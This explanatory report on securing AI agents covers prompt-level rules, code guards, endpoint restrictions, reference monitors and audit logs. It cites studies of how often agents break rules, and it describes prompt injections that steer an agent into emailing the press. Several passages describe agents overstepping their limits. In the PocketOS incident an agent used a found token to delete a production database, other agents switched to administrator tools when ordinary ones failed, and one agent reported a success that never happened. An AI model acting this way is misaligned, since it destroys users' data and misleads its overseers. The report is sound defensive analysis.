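# Append-only audit trails and API-level restrictions for AI agents: what they guarantee and what they cannot

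## How an agent acts, and where a rule can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools to act on other systems, for example by reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The model itself only produces text, but when a program acts on that text, a mistaken or manipulated sentence can lead it to delete a file or send an email to the wrong person. Whoever deploys the agent will therefore want to limit what it may do and keep some record of what it did. People set limits in the agent's instructions, in the software that carries out its actions, or at the services that receive its requests. A limit at the receiving service is an *API-level restriction*, named after the application programming interface through which programs call one another. To record what the agent did, people keep a log, preferably an *append-only* one, to which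 software may add records but whose existing records nobody may change or remove.

The software around the model is called the *harness*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines it as everything in an agent except the model. The harness assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) also requires at least one control, such as a limit or a verification step, that does not depend on the model following instructions. The *context* is all the text the model receives for one step: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier turns, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists "deciding what the model sees" among the harness's jobs. During a run, the model can observe the world only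 through the context.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case constructed for teaching; no agent was run. A firm deploys a document agent that may read one matter folder (the papers of a single legal matter), summarise it and email documents. The task involves one outside counsel, a lawyer who advises the firm but does not work in it. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. This section uses a simpler rule, "email only outside counsel", to show where a rule can be placed.

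### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks the agent to send counsel the signed lease. The harness first builds the context. In the family of open-source agents described in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), the harness combines the agent's identity file, relevant memories, the session history and descriptions of the available tools into a system prompt, then adds the user's message after it. The tool descriptions are also text, and OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that they go into the system message and count against the model's context limit. The model "has" a tool called `send_email` only in the sense that its context contains the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.

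The model then answers in prose or with a structured request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the requests its Claude models make, which contain an identifier, the name of a tool, and an input object holding the arguments. The document agent's first request is to read a file in the matter folder. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. The next request names `send_email`, counsel's address and the attachment. No email exists yet. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own"; the request is text that another program may or may not act on.

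The harness parses the request, finds the matching function and uses a credential to call the mail service. Zhao's firm uses OAuth, a widespread standard for delegated access, in which an authorization server issues each permission as a *grant* and an access token carries it. The *scope* of a credential is the set of actions and resources it permits. The model does not need to see the credential. In its guidance on secure deployment, Anthropic describes a proxy outside the agent's environment that inserts the credential into outgoing requests.

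The *endpoint*, at the far end, is the address where a service accepts a request for an action. In this example it belongs to the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. Under IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, the receiving service authenticates the agent and then checks whether it is authorized to make this request, taking into account the user it acts for. The gateway delivers the email, computes a hash of the attachment (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and returns a result. The harness adds that result to the context, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a step limit.

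Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers. The developer's harness usually receives the response after the tool has already run, so a check in the harness comes too late to block the call.

### Where "email only outside counsel" can stand

The easiest place to put a rule is the system prompt. The operator writes a sentence, the harness includes it in the context, and the rule works if the model's next output follows it. Pirch and colleagues found that the agents they studied usually have security instructions of this kind. They class these instructions as suggestions because later text in the same context can override them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about rules that developers train into a model. A rule never to do X then holds with some probability, which varies with the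 input. A check that is right 99 times in 100 would be good enough for most purposes, but an attacker can search for the inputs that make it fail.

A second place for a rule is between the model's request and the mail service. A few lines of code in the harness can compare the recipient with counsel's address and drop the request if the two differ. The code checks only the recipient argument, so no text in the context alters its result. OpenAI's guide recommends a stronger version, in which the developer leaves out of the tool any argument the application already knows and has code fill it in. The guide offers this as advice on reliability, not security. If a tool for mailing counsel takes no recipient argument, the model cannot supply a wrong address.

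But code in the harness governs only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also has a shell or a chat account, it can send a document out that way, and Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker blocked on one channel will choose another. In all four agents they tested, the code controlling file access also runs at the same privilege level as the code processing input, so a compromise of one endangers the other. A separate gateway that all email must pass through avoids both weaknesses for email. Engineers call such a gateway a reference monitor if it also resists tampering and is small enough to verify.

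The rule can also be placed in the mail service, through the account's settings or the token's scope. The service then refuses any other recipient, regardless of what the prompt contained or the harness passed on. An *endpoint restriction* is a rule that code enforces at the endpoint, or at a gateway every request must pass through, regardless of what anyone told the model. Zhao's firm has no such restriction on recipients. Its list of tools allows `send_email` to any domain, although the task involves only one lawyer.

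That gap is common. Pirch and colleagues tested whether someone who could only exchange messages with an agent could make it write to third parties. All four agents did so within three attempts, even though they were built around replying to whoever wrote to them.

A rule about recipients is easy to enforce in code because the recipient is a named field in the request. A rule such as "disclose no identifying information" is harder because it doesn't correspond to any field. Browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules at that level make little sense; they point to a project that checks the web requests the clicks produce. The code must also have the permitted recipients before the request arrives. That is easy with one outside counsel, but a general assistant's permissions have to be derived from a task the user has only just typed.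 Christodorescu and colleagues count deriving such permissions safely among the open research problems.

It also matters where the user gives approval. If the user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, the harness collects the click and could in principle record it wrongly or skip the confirmation. If the user instead approves a grant for this recipient and this attachment at the authorization server, the mail gateway can verify the approval itself.

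### Where a record can be written, and by whom

Several of the programs along this path can keep a record, and different parties run them.

| Record | Writer | What it can hold about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | the harness | the tool, the recipient, the attachment's hash, the grant relied on |
| Grant log | the authorization server | who approved which recipient and attachment, and when |
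| Delivery log | the mail gateway | the recipient and hash of what went out |
| Model traffic | the model's provider, or a proxy on the connection | the context sent to the model and the output it returned |

Zhao's case includes an email for which three of these logs agree. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorization server logged that a user had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment. The agent log shows the call at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery a second later, with a matching hash that it had computed itself.

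Such agreement requires more than one writer, and most agents have only one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in each of them the harness alone writes the record of a run. (Zhao names "the agent" as the writer of the agent log, but the code that writes it is the harness.) Dai and colleagues also point out that every harness must call the model and act on its environment, and that someone else can keep a second record at either point. The mail gateway is one place where someone else can record the harness's actions.

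Pirch and colleagues would have the log include tool calls, incoming and outgoing messages, prompt construction, permission checks, use of credentials and changes to memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging, including records of the plans an agent rejected, and makes the organisations that deploy the agent responsible for configuring the logging and protecting the log against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their trails coherent.

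### Who may cause harm, and what each can write to

**An outsider** has no account at the firm but can write documents that end up in the matter folder, messages that reach the agent, and web pages that it may open. A *prompt injection* is text placed in such material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Outsiders can also publish skills, which are add-on packages that users install to extend an agent. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 count of hundreds of malicious skills. In their tests, attackers had no direct access to the machine or its files, but an attacker who could only send messages still gained write access to the log files of three of the four agents, because the agents themselves had that access.

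**A user** writes the requests, may add files, and gives the approvals. The user of the document agent might ask it to send the lease to a journalist, or might mistype counsel's address. When several people share one agent, a user may also be able to reach the others' data. Pirch and colleagues could read another user's session in all four agents and alter it in three.

**The operator** writes the system prompt and the tool descriptions, runs the harness and usually keeps the agent log. The operator therefore controls every word of the context and can insert earlier turns that never took place. Zhao's formal model treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, and assumes that this party may omit actions from its own log but never invents them. The delivery log and the grant log are outside the operator's control only if other people run the gateway and the authorization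 server. Zhao's firm has other teams to run them, but a small company may not.

An insider with access to the log, such as a database administrator, may have no influence on the agent but can change the record of what it did. For example, after the agent sends an email, the insider could delete the record or change the recipient it lists. A hash chain, which ties each record to all the earlier ones, is used to expose such changes.

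The model can write only its own output, but tools let that output reach whatever the credentials permit. Part of it also returns as context for the next step or is saved in memory files that persist between sessions. This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Macedo describes an agent that meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened, which is also a reason not to accept the model's own summary as a record. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as wholly untrusted, as an operating system treats its users, because they see little prospect of making models immune to manipulation. An email to the wrong address looks the same at the gateway whether the model erred, ignored the prompt or followed an instruction planted by an outsider, so the cause hardly matters for a check placed there.

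### Prevention, detection and proof

*Prevention* means the forbidden email does not leave. *Detection* means somebody learns that it left, or that the agent tried to send it, early enough to respond. *Proof* means someone who was not present can later establish what happened without relying on the word of the party under suspicion.

A rule in the prompt can prevent some violations, but it leaves no record when it fails, so it provides neither detection nor proof. An endpoint restriction blocks the forbidden requests that reach it and can raise an alarm about them. A log doesn't block anything, though it may deter a person who knows about it. It allows detection only if someone reads it, and it provides proof only if the reader has reason to trust whoever wrote it.

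Blocking an action without recording the attempt can leave a gap in the audit trail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's draft email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent completed the task cleanly or worked around the policy.

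The reverse happens at Zhao's firm, where the logs prove a breach but don't prevent it. On 6 March the document agent emails an attachment to `press@example.net` after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The gateway logs the delivery. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant that covers it. Together the two records show that the email breached the firm's policy, but only after the press has received the document. Zhao's remedy is to have the gateway check for a grant before it delivers, which would have stopped this email. Neither arrangement would show what the user understood when clicking "confirm".

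## Rules written in the prompt, and how often they are broken

An operator can add a rule to the system prompt in a minute, such as one that lets the document agent email only outside counsel, and the agent will usually follow it. Several studies published in 2026 measured how often agents break such rules. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of a breach, so their rates can't be averaged.

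### What the rule does inside the model

A language model receives its context as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer or tool request is complete. A rule in the prompt is part of that sequence and affects those probabilities. For example, "email only outside counsel" makes a request to email a journalist less likely, but still possible. The model has no separate part that checks the finished request against the rule and blocks violations.

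The model processes the lease and a stranger's email in the same computation, so later text can override the rule. Developers can set the software to pick the most probable token every time, which makes the output more repeatable but doesn't enforce the rule. If the most probable request in some context breaks the rule, the software will pick that request each time.

Small failure rates also add up over a long run. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule on each call, the chance of at least one breach in 100 calls would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real failures cluster around particular inputs, so this is only a rough estimate.

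### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which describes a way to train models to give some text priority over other text. They ranked text by its source, with the system message above the user's messages and both above the results of tool calls. In some training examples the lower-ranked text was compatible with the higher-ranked instructions, and they trained the model to follow both. In others the two conflicted, and they trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. By default, they give tool results no authority.

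This kind of training makes a model more likely to ignore orders in a stranger's document, but it does not guarantee that the model will. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities, so that answers that follow the ranking become more likely on the training examples and, the developers hope, on similar inputs. The labels that mark text as system, user or tool are tokens in the sequence, and no program checks them before the model acts on the text they mark. The ranking also does not restrain an operator who writes the top-ranked text or forges earlier turns of the conversation.

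There is some evidence that safety training can reduce one kind of unsafe behavior without much effect on another. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a published training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. They measured each model's harmfulness score on a benchmark of such requests, and how often it used a tool with more privileges than its task required. Ministral-8B's harmfulness score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't a flaw in AgentAlign, which wasn't designed to reduce the use of over-privileged tools. But with both models, an operator would have been wrong to assume that a model that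 refused harmful requests would also respect other limits.

### Rules that code could have checked

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, focused on rules that ordinary code can check, so they could count most breaches without using another model as a judge. They call these checks *symbolic guardrails*. One checks that the customer owns a ticket before the agent can cancel it. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5 and had the full policy in the system prompt in every condition, while another model played the user. In the runs without guardrails, the checks only recorded what they would have blocked.

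| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke a checkable rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300), eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records (300), general web requests | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | not run |
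| Medical records, hostile users (50), eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |
| Medical records, hostile users (50), general web requests | GPT-5 | 78% | not measured | not measured |

With the guardrails on, the rate of such breaches is zero by design, because the code rejects every call that fails a check, but nobody measured it. The 20% to 78% without them may include calls that nobody could show to be compliant, along with proven breaches. Some checks need a detail that was not an input to the original tool, such as who wants the ticket cancelled. In those cases the researchers paused the run and asked the model for the detail, and if the model couldn't supply it, they counted the run as unsafe. The medical rules are also artificial, since a model and an automated hazard analysis produced them.

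Upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut breaches on the airline tasks from 52% to 20% of runs, though the researchers couldn't classify another tenth of GPT-5's runs. Breaches on the ordinary medical tasks also fell, from 39% to 23%, when the agent had eight specific tools instead of general web requests, with the same model and written policy. Some of the rules were very simple. For example, the airline policy forbids cancelling a flight that has already flown, but the benchmark's cancellation tool doesn't check for this, so an agent that overlooks the rule can cancel the flight.

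With the checks in place, task completion held steady or rose in these tests, though only the gains on the in-car tasks and on the medical tasks with eight tools were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the agent learns from the error message what was wrong and can then try something permitted.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that material an agent reads may inform it but may not authorise an action with outside effects. GPT-5.4-mini was tested with the policy in two forms, as text in the prompt and as a runtime guard that inspects each tool call before it runs. The test had 100 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones, drawn from coding, file management, finance, law and telecoms. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time with no defence, 17% with the prompt and 4% with the guard. The share of benign tasks the agent usefully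 completed stayed at 86% with the prompt but fell to 75% with the guard.

The written policy stopped about five attacks in 100 without reducing completed work, while AIRGuard stopped 18 but lowered task completion by eleven points. The result probably differs from that of Hong and colleagues because their checks enforce conditions somebody had written down for one job, whereas AIRGuard has to infer from the task what the user has authorised. When it infers too narrowly, it blocks legitimate work.

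### When the guard is also a model

It is unclear whether AIRGuard reached 4% with deterministic code alone. One step of the guard estimates how risky a sensitive action is, and Qin and colleagues list using a language model consistently in that step as future work. The estimate can also be wrong. On a second benchmark of 91 attacks, eight got past the guard when the agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, five of them because the guard didn't classify the decisive action as dangerous.

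*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on policies such as a cap on transfers or a rule that users may open only their own records. Every violation in the test goes through a tool the agent is allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would catch none of them. The main test contains 535 requests designed to cause a violation and 535 legitimate ones. When the agent hadn't seen the policy, violating calls went through for 98.5% of the requests designed to cause them. That figure is high by design, since an agent that doesn't know about a limit has no reason to observe it. With the policy in the prompt, the rate fell to 14.8%, and the agent refused 8.8% of the legitimate requests.

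The researchers then took an agent that hadn't seen the policy and placed a separate guard between it and the tools. The guard was Qwen3-14B, a language model they had trained for ten rounds on examples of compliant and violating calls. It let violations through in 8.2% of the hostile cases and blocked 7.5% of the legitimate ones. Other models did worse as guards. GPT-6-luna missed 16.6%, more than the agent that had simply read the policy. Shang and colleagues used executable checks to help build and label their cases but left them out of the comparison, so their figures only compare one model's judgement with another's. They note that complete checks can still be used directly where they exist.

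The same caution applies to *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ran six models through 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Safety instructions in the prompt raised the overall score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.5, but lowered that of GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.3. Guards that checked each proposed tool call raised every model's score, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. With Claude Opus 4.5 on one framework, the guards turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and two of 429 successes into failures.

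All three of these guards, which Naik and colleagues call "rule-based", run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that also generated the scenarios and judged the results. The scores measure whether the agent called the right tools and gave a correct answer. An agent can lose points for forgetting a necessary step even if it breaks no rule, so the study measures reliability more than obedience. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, whose agent framework is one of the three tested.

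### What written rules are good for

Some rules can only be written as instructions. Hong and colleagues found 126 rules that an agent could keep or break in the policies of their three benchmarks. They judged that code could enforce 93 of them, nearly always with a simple check. Most of the remaining 33 concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One airline rule, for example, forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but it would then also block a passenger who asks to be paid back for a ruined holiday, which a model can usually recognize as a request for compensation.

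Written rules are also easy to add, and they reduce the number of forbidden calls that an agent attempts, as the fall from 98.5% to 14.8% shows. This is useful even where code enforces the same rule, because an agent that knows the limit can choose a permitted action without first making a call that fails. But every added rule takes up context, and Hong and colleagues cite evidence that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows. They kept the full policy in the prompt throughout, so their experiment can't show which sentences an operator could safely delete once code enforces them.

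A rule also has to be specific. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no rule and another 24% gave only broad goals. One benchmark prohibits the agent from fulfilling "anything unsafe" but doesn't define "unsafe". Only seven of the 80 had rules precise enough to check against the agent's actions, so a poor score on many of the others may reflect a disagreement about what the rule was.

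### When the ordinary tool fails

Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. Yang and colleagues built 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three of the tools had modest privileges and three had broad ones, such as an administrator's override. The first call to any modest tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have worked. Six of the eleven models tested used a broad tool before trying all three modest ones in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

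The errors led GPT-5.2 to use broad tools more often. It began with one in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. In one run with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the user wanted to enrol a student in a biology course. When the advisers' enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, the agent next called an administrative tool that skips the normal constraints, although two ordinary enrolment tools were still available.

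Yang and colleagues then added a rule to the prompt that the agent should prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before going higher. This reduced the use of broad tools in the three small Qwen3 models they tried, but the effect weakened once calls began to fail. Further training worked better and brought Qwen3-8B down to 27%. They didn't test enforcement, but an agent without the administrator's tool can't switch to it.

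### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent ran into an obstacle of this kind at PocketOS and found a credential that granted far too much access. PocketOS is a US company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X on 25 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's database was on Railway, a cloud hosting provider.

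In Crane's account, quoted by Financial Express, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume, using an API token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS used the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says Railway's token creation process didn't warn him that the token gave access to the whole Railway API, including deleting volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for keeping one in its code.

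The agent then sent a single deletion request. The API required no confirmation and did not limit the request to staging. Crane said the whole process took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, deleting it also deleted them. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports that the newest remaining full backup was three months old. On the Saturday morning, car rental operators had no booking records for the customers arriving at their lots, and staff began reconstructing reservations from payment logs, calendars and confirmation emails.

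Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane on X: "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Financial Express and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* both report that Railway later recovered it. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from recent months, which conflicts with those reports but may describe the situation before the recovery.

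Railway confirmed part of the story in a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Deletions through its API took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it", while deletions in its web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay. The summary in daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database* adds that the agent took the token from disk, that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, and that it is working on how users set a token's scope. The details of the credential mismatch, the missing warning and the later exchange with the agent come from Crane's account.

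Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and the agent cited an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a tool for managing versions of source code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command. Read literally, the rule didn't cover the deletion, and a program that enforced it that way would have allowed the request. A careful human engineer would have seen that the rule's purpose also covered a production database. The main advantage of a rule in words is that it can be interpreted by its purpose, but the agent didn't do that here. A token that could change only domains would have blocked the request however the agent interpreted the rule.

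Press reports called the agent's reply a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. The model produced this text the same way it produces all its output, from a context that presumably included the deletion and certainly included a demand for an explanation. Given such a context, a model is likely to produce an apology that fits the known facts, whatever computation led to the deletion request, so the reply is not evidence of why the agent acted. Some of its claims can be checked against other records. A complete log of the tool calls would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, and a record of the context would show whether it included the rule about git commands.

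## How a restriction at the endpoint works

The idea of placing a separate checker between a program and whatever it could damage is much older than AI agents. In 1972 James Anderson described such a checker, the *reference monitor*, in a study of computer security for the US Air Force. He required that the programs it checks be unable to alter it, that every request pass through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed several design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, *complete mediation*, matches Anderson's requirement that every request pass through the check. Another, *least privilege*, means that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires.

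A few lines of code that check a recipient can meet all three requirements, but a language model can't meet the third, because nobody can verify its billions of weights.

Even a flawless monitor allows any action within the permissions it enforces. The PocketOS token's scope permitted the deletion, so a monitor that enforced that scope perfectly would have let it through.

### A policy for the document agent

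Suppose the firm puts a monitor in front of its file store and its mail service and gives it this policy, in an invented notation:

```
allow read_file   when folder = "matter-0417"
allow send_email  when to = "counsel@example.org"
                  at most once per task
refuse everything else
```

A user asks the agent to send counsel the signed lease. The agent requests `send_email` with counsel's address and the file. The monitor finds a rule for that tool. The recipient matches the rule and the task's email count is 0, so the monitor raises the count to 1 and passes the request to the mail service.

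The agent then opens another document in the folder. This one contains a planted instruction, and the agent requests `send_email` to `press@example.net`. No rule covers that recipient, so the monitor refuses the request and the count stays at 1.

Later the user notices a missing page and asks the agent to send counsel the complete lease. The recipient is correct, but the count has reached its limit, so the monitor blocks this request too. The user had a good reason to ask, but somebody at the firm now has to raise the limit. The same limit would stop a manipulated agent from sending counsel forty emails.

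### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent that also has the mail account's password can bypass the policy by logging in directly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design for cloud infrastructure in which the agent holds no lasting credentials for making changes. The agent proposes a change, and an admission service approves it by signing a certificate that names the operation, target, parameters and validity period. A program called the broker then compares the agent's request with the certificate. If they match, the broker obtains a short-lived credential for that one operation, makes the call itself and signs a record of the result.

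The broker also checks whether anything has changed since the approval. In He and Yu's example, an agent has permission to open a firewall port for part of a network, but that part goes out of service before the agent acts, so the broker refuses. It also refuses if it can't reach the service that lists revoked approvals. Each certificate contains a number that works only once. The broker reserves the number before it calls the cloud service, so nobody can reuse the certificate, even if the call fails.

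A cloud provider's permission system may be able to restrict a credential to one resource but not to one value of one parameter. In He and Yu's design, the broker then refuses the request unless all such requests must pass through a proxy that can enforce the missing limit. The design also depends on the cloud service rejecting changes from every identity except the broker's. If an old administrator key still works, an agent that finds it can bypass the broker.

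### Rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy language for tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that match. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern. The monitor applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. An organisation can also set rules for all tasks, which the rules for a single task can't override.

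In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, nobody knows which tools the task requires until the agent has read the email. Progent therefore lets the model propose changes to the rules during the run, when a planted instruction may already have influenced the model.

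Progent decides whether a policy change needs approval by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions mechanically, makes the comparison. Any other change requires approval, which the operator can leave to a person or set to automatic acceptance or refusal.

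*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) divides rules into permits, requirements and forbids. A call goes ahead only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds and no forbid applies. Rules can refer to earlier events, so a policy can let the agent cancel a flight only after it has looked up the booking.

LeanGuard also blocks a call if it can't evaluate a relevant rule. Suppose a rule blocks an email when the client's file is marked "confidential". If the field for that mark is missing, LeanGuard treats this as an error and blocks the call. Carelessly written code might let the email through, because a missing value doesn't equal "confidential".

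### Quotas and single-use approvals

To enforce a quota, the monitor must remember earlier calls. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that does this and a test on a task much like the document agent's, in which an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. Every effect needs a permission on two lists, one for the user and one for the application, and each permission has its own count. A call to two recipients counts as two uses. The monitor also rejects argument names that the policy doesn't list, so a forgotten "bcc" field can't carry a second address.

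Agenra counts each call against the quota before it runs the tool, and the call still counts if the tool fails. This is because an error doesn't prove that the action didn't happen. For example, a mail server may deliver a message and then lose the connection. Dyad, an open-source app builder whose message quota Shivakumar and colleagues also studied, restores the quota when a message fails. That is more convenient for users, but it would be risky for an action that is unsafe to repeat.

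An approval in Agenra applies to one exact call and works once. If the agent edits the summary after the reviewer approves it, the approval no longer matches. If the agent regenerates the summary, it needs a new approval even if the text is identical, because Agenra tracks which stored value the reviewer approved. The monitor marks the approval as spent before it invokes the tool.

Quotas make a policy harder to edit safely, because widening one permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the policy lists the permission for B first. Someone then widens that permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the monitor uses up the first permission that fits, which is now the widened one, so the agent can no longer delete B. The original permission for A is still unused, so the agent could delete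 A a second time if someone restored it.

Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for this kind of loss and tested it on 51 policy changes they wrote. It certified all 21 changes that preserved every earlier workflow and none of the 30 that didn't. The certificate doesn't cover safety. For example, raising Alice's quota from one email to two preserves every old workflow but also lets the agent send the report twice.

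### What the agent learns from a refusal

After refusing a call, a monitor can end the run, ask a person, or return a message to the agent. By default, Progent returns the reason for the refusal and a reminder of the user's task. Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of such explanations on five Qwen models. In one group of runs, the agent learned only that the call had not gone ahead. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

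Agents that received only a refusal often sent the same call again. When refusals included an explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents completed after meeting the missing condition rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. More than 90% of refused actions still never went through, which was the right outcome for many of them.

An agent following a planted instruction also receives the explanation and learns from it what the policy requires. This does little harm if the agent can't meet the requirement itself, for example because the user has to confirm the action on a separate screen. It matters more if the agent can meet the requirement by changing a few words in an argument.

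### The soundness theorem

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states precisely what a monitor guarantees. In its example, an agent testing the security of a client's website may send two kinds of read request to the client's domain, up to 10,000 in total, and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

They call each attempted effect an *event* and the list of events that actually happen a *trace*, written τ. The policy is a *contract*, C. An event e is admissible after the trace τ, written Adm(e, τ, C), if it meets five conditions:

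- its target is in scope;
- the contract allows this kind of effect;
- the contract doesn't forbid it;
- its cost, added to the cost of all earlier events, stays within every budget;
- any disclosure it declares goes to a permitted destination.

A trace e₁, …, eₙ satisfies the contract, written τ ⊨ C, if each event was admissible after the events before it. Now take any finite list P of proposed events. The monitor goes through P in order, lets the admissible events happen and drops the others. Call the result Run_C(P). The theorem is that

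Run_C(P) ⊨ C for every finite P.

The proof goes one event at a time. The trace starts empty, and an empty trace satisfies the contract. Suppose the trace satisfies the contract so far. If the monitor refuses the next proposal, the trace stays the same. If it allows the proposal, the event was admissible after exactly this trace, so the longer trace also satisfies the contract.

The proof makes no assumption about where P came from, so it holds even if the model is mistaken, manipulated or deliberately trying to break the contract. For the document agent, P contains the three email requests and Run_C(P) contains only the first email to counsel.

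The argument is short because the monitor, by definition, admits only what the contract allows. It is harder to make a real system match that definition, because every effect must reach the monitor before it happens, and the monitor must read it correctly. David and colleagues call this the *Effect Observability Assumption* and leave whoever deploys the agent to ensure that it holds. They checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, but this doesn't establish that a firm's gateway receives every email.

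The effect of a request can be hard to determine. If a contract permits requests to any subdomain of `example.com`, one of those names may lead to another company's server or to a machine on an internal network, and its destination may change over time. A monitor that compares only names would approve a request to a machine outside the intended scope. In David and colleagues' design, a compiler translates the names into permitted network addresses under a fixed policy and repeats the translation at set intervals. The document agent could have a similar problem if counsel's email address forwarded mail to a large group.

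The theorem also holds for a monitor that refuses everything. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore search separately for a run that completes the task, and label a policy "vacuous" if it permits neither a violation nor a useful result.

### What no monitor can enforce

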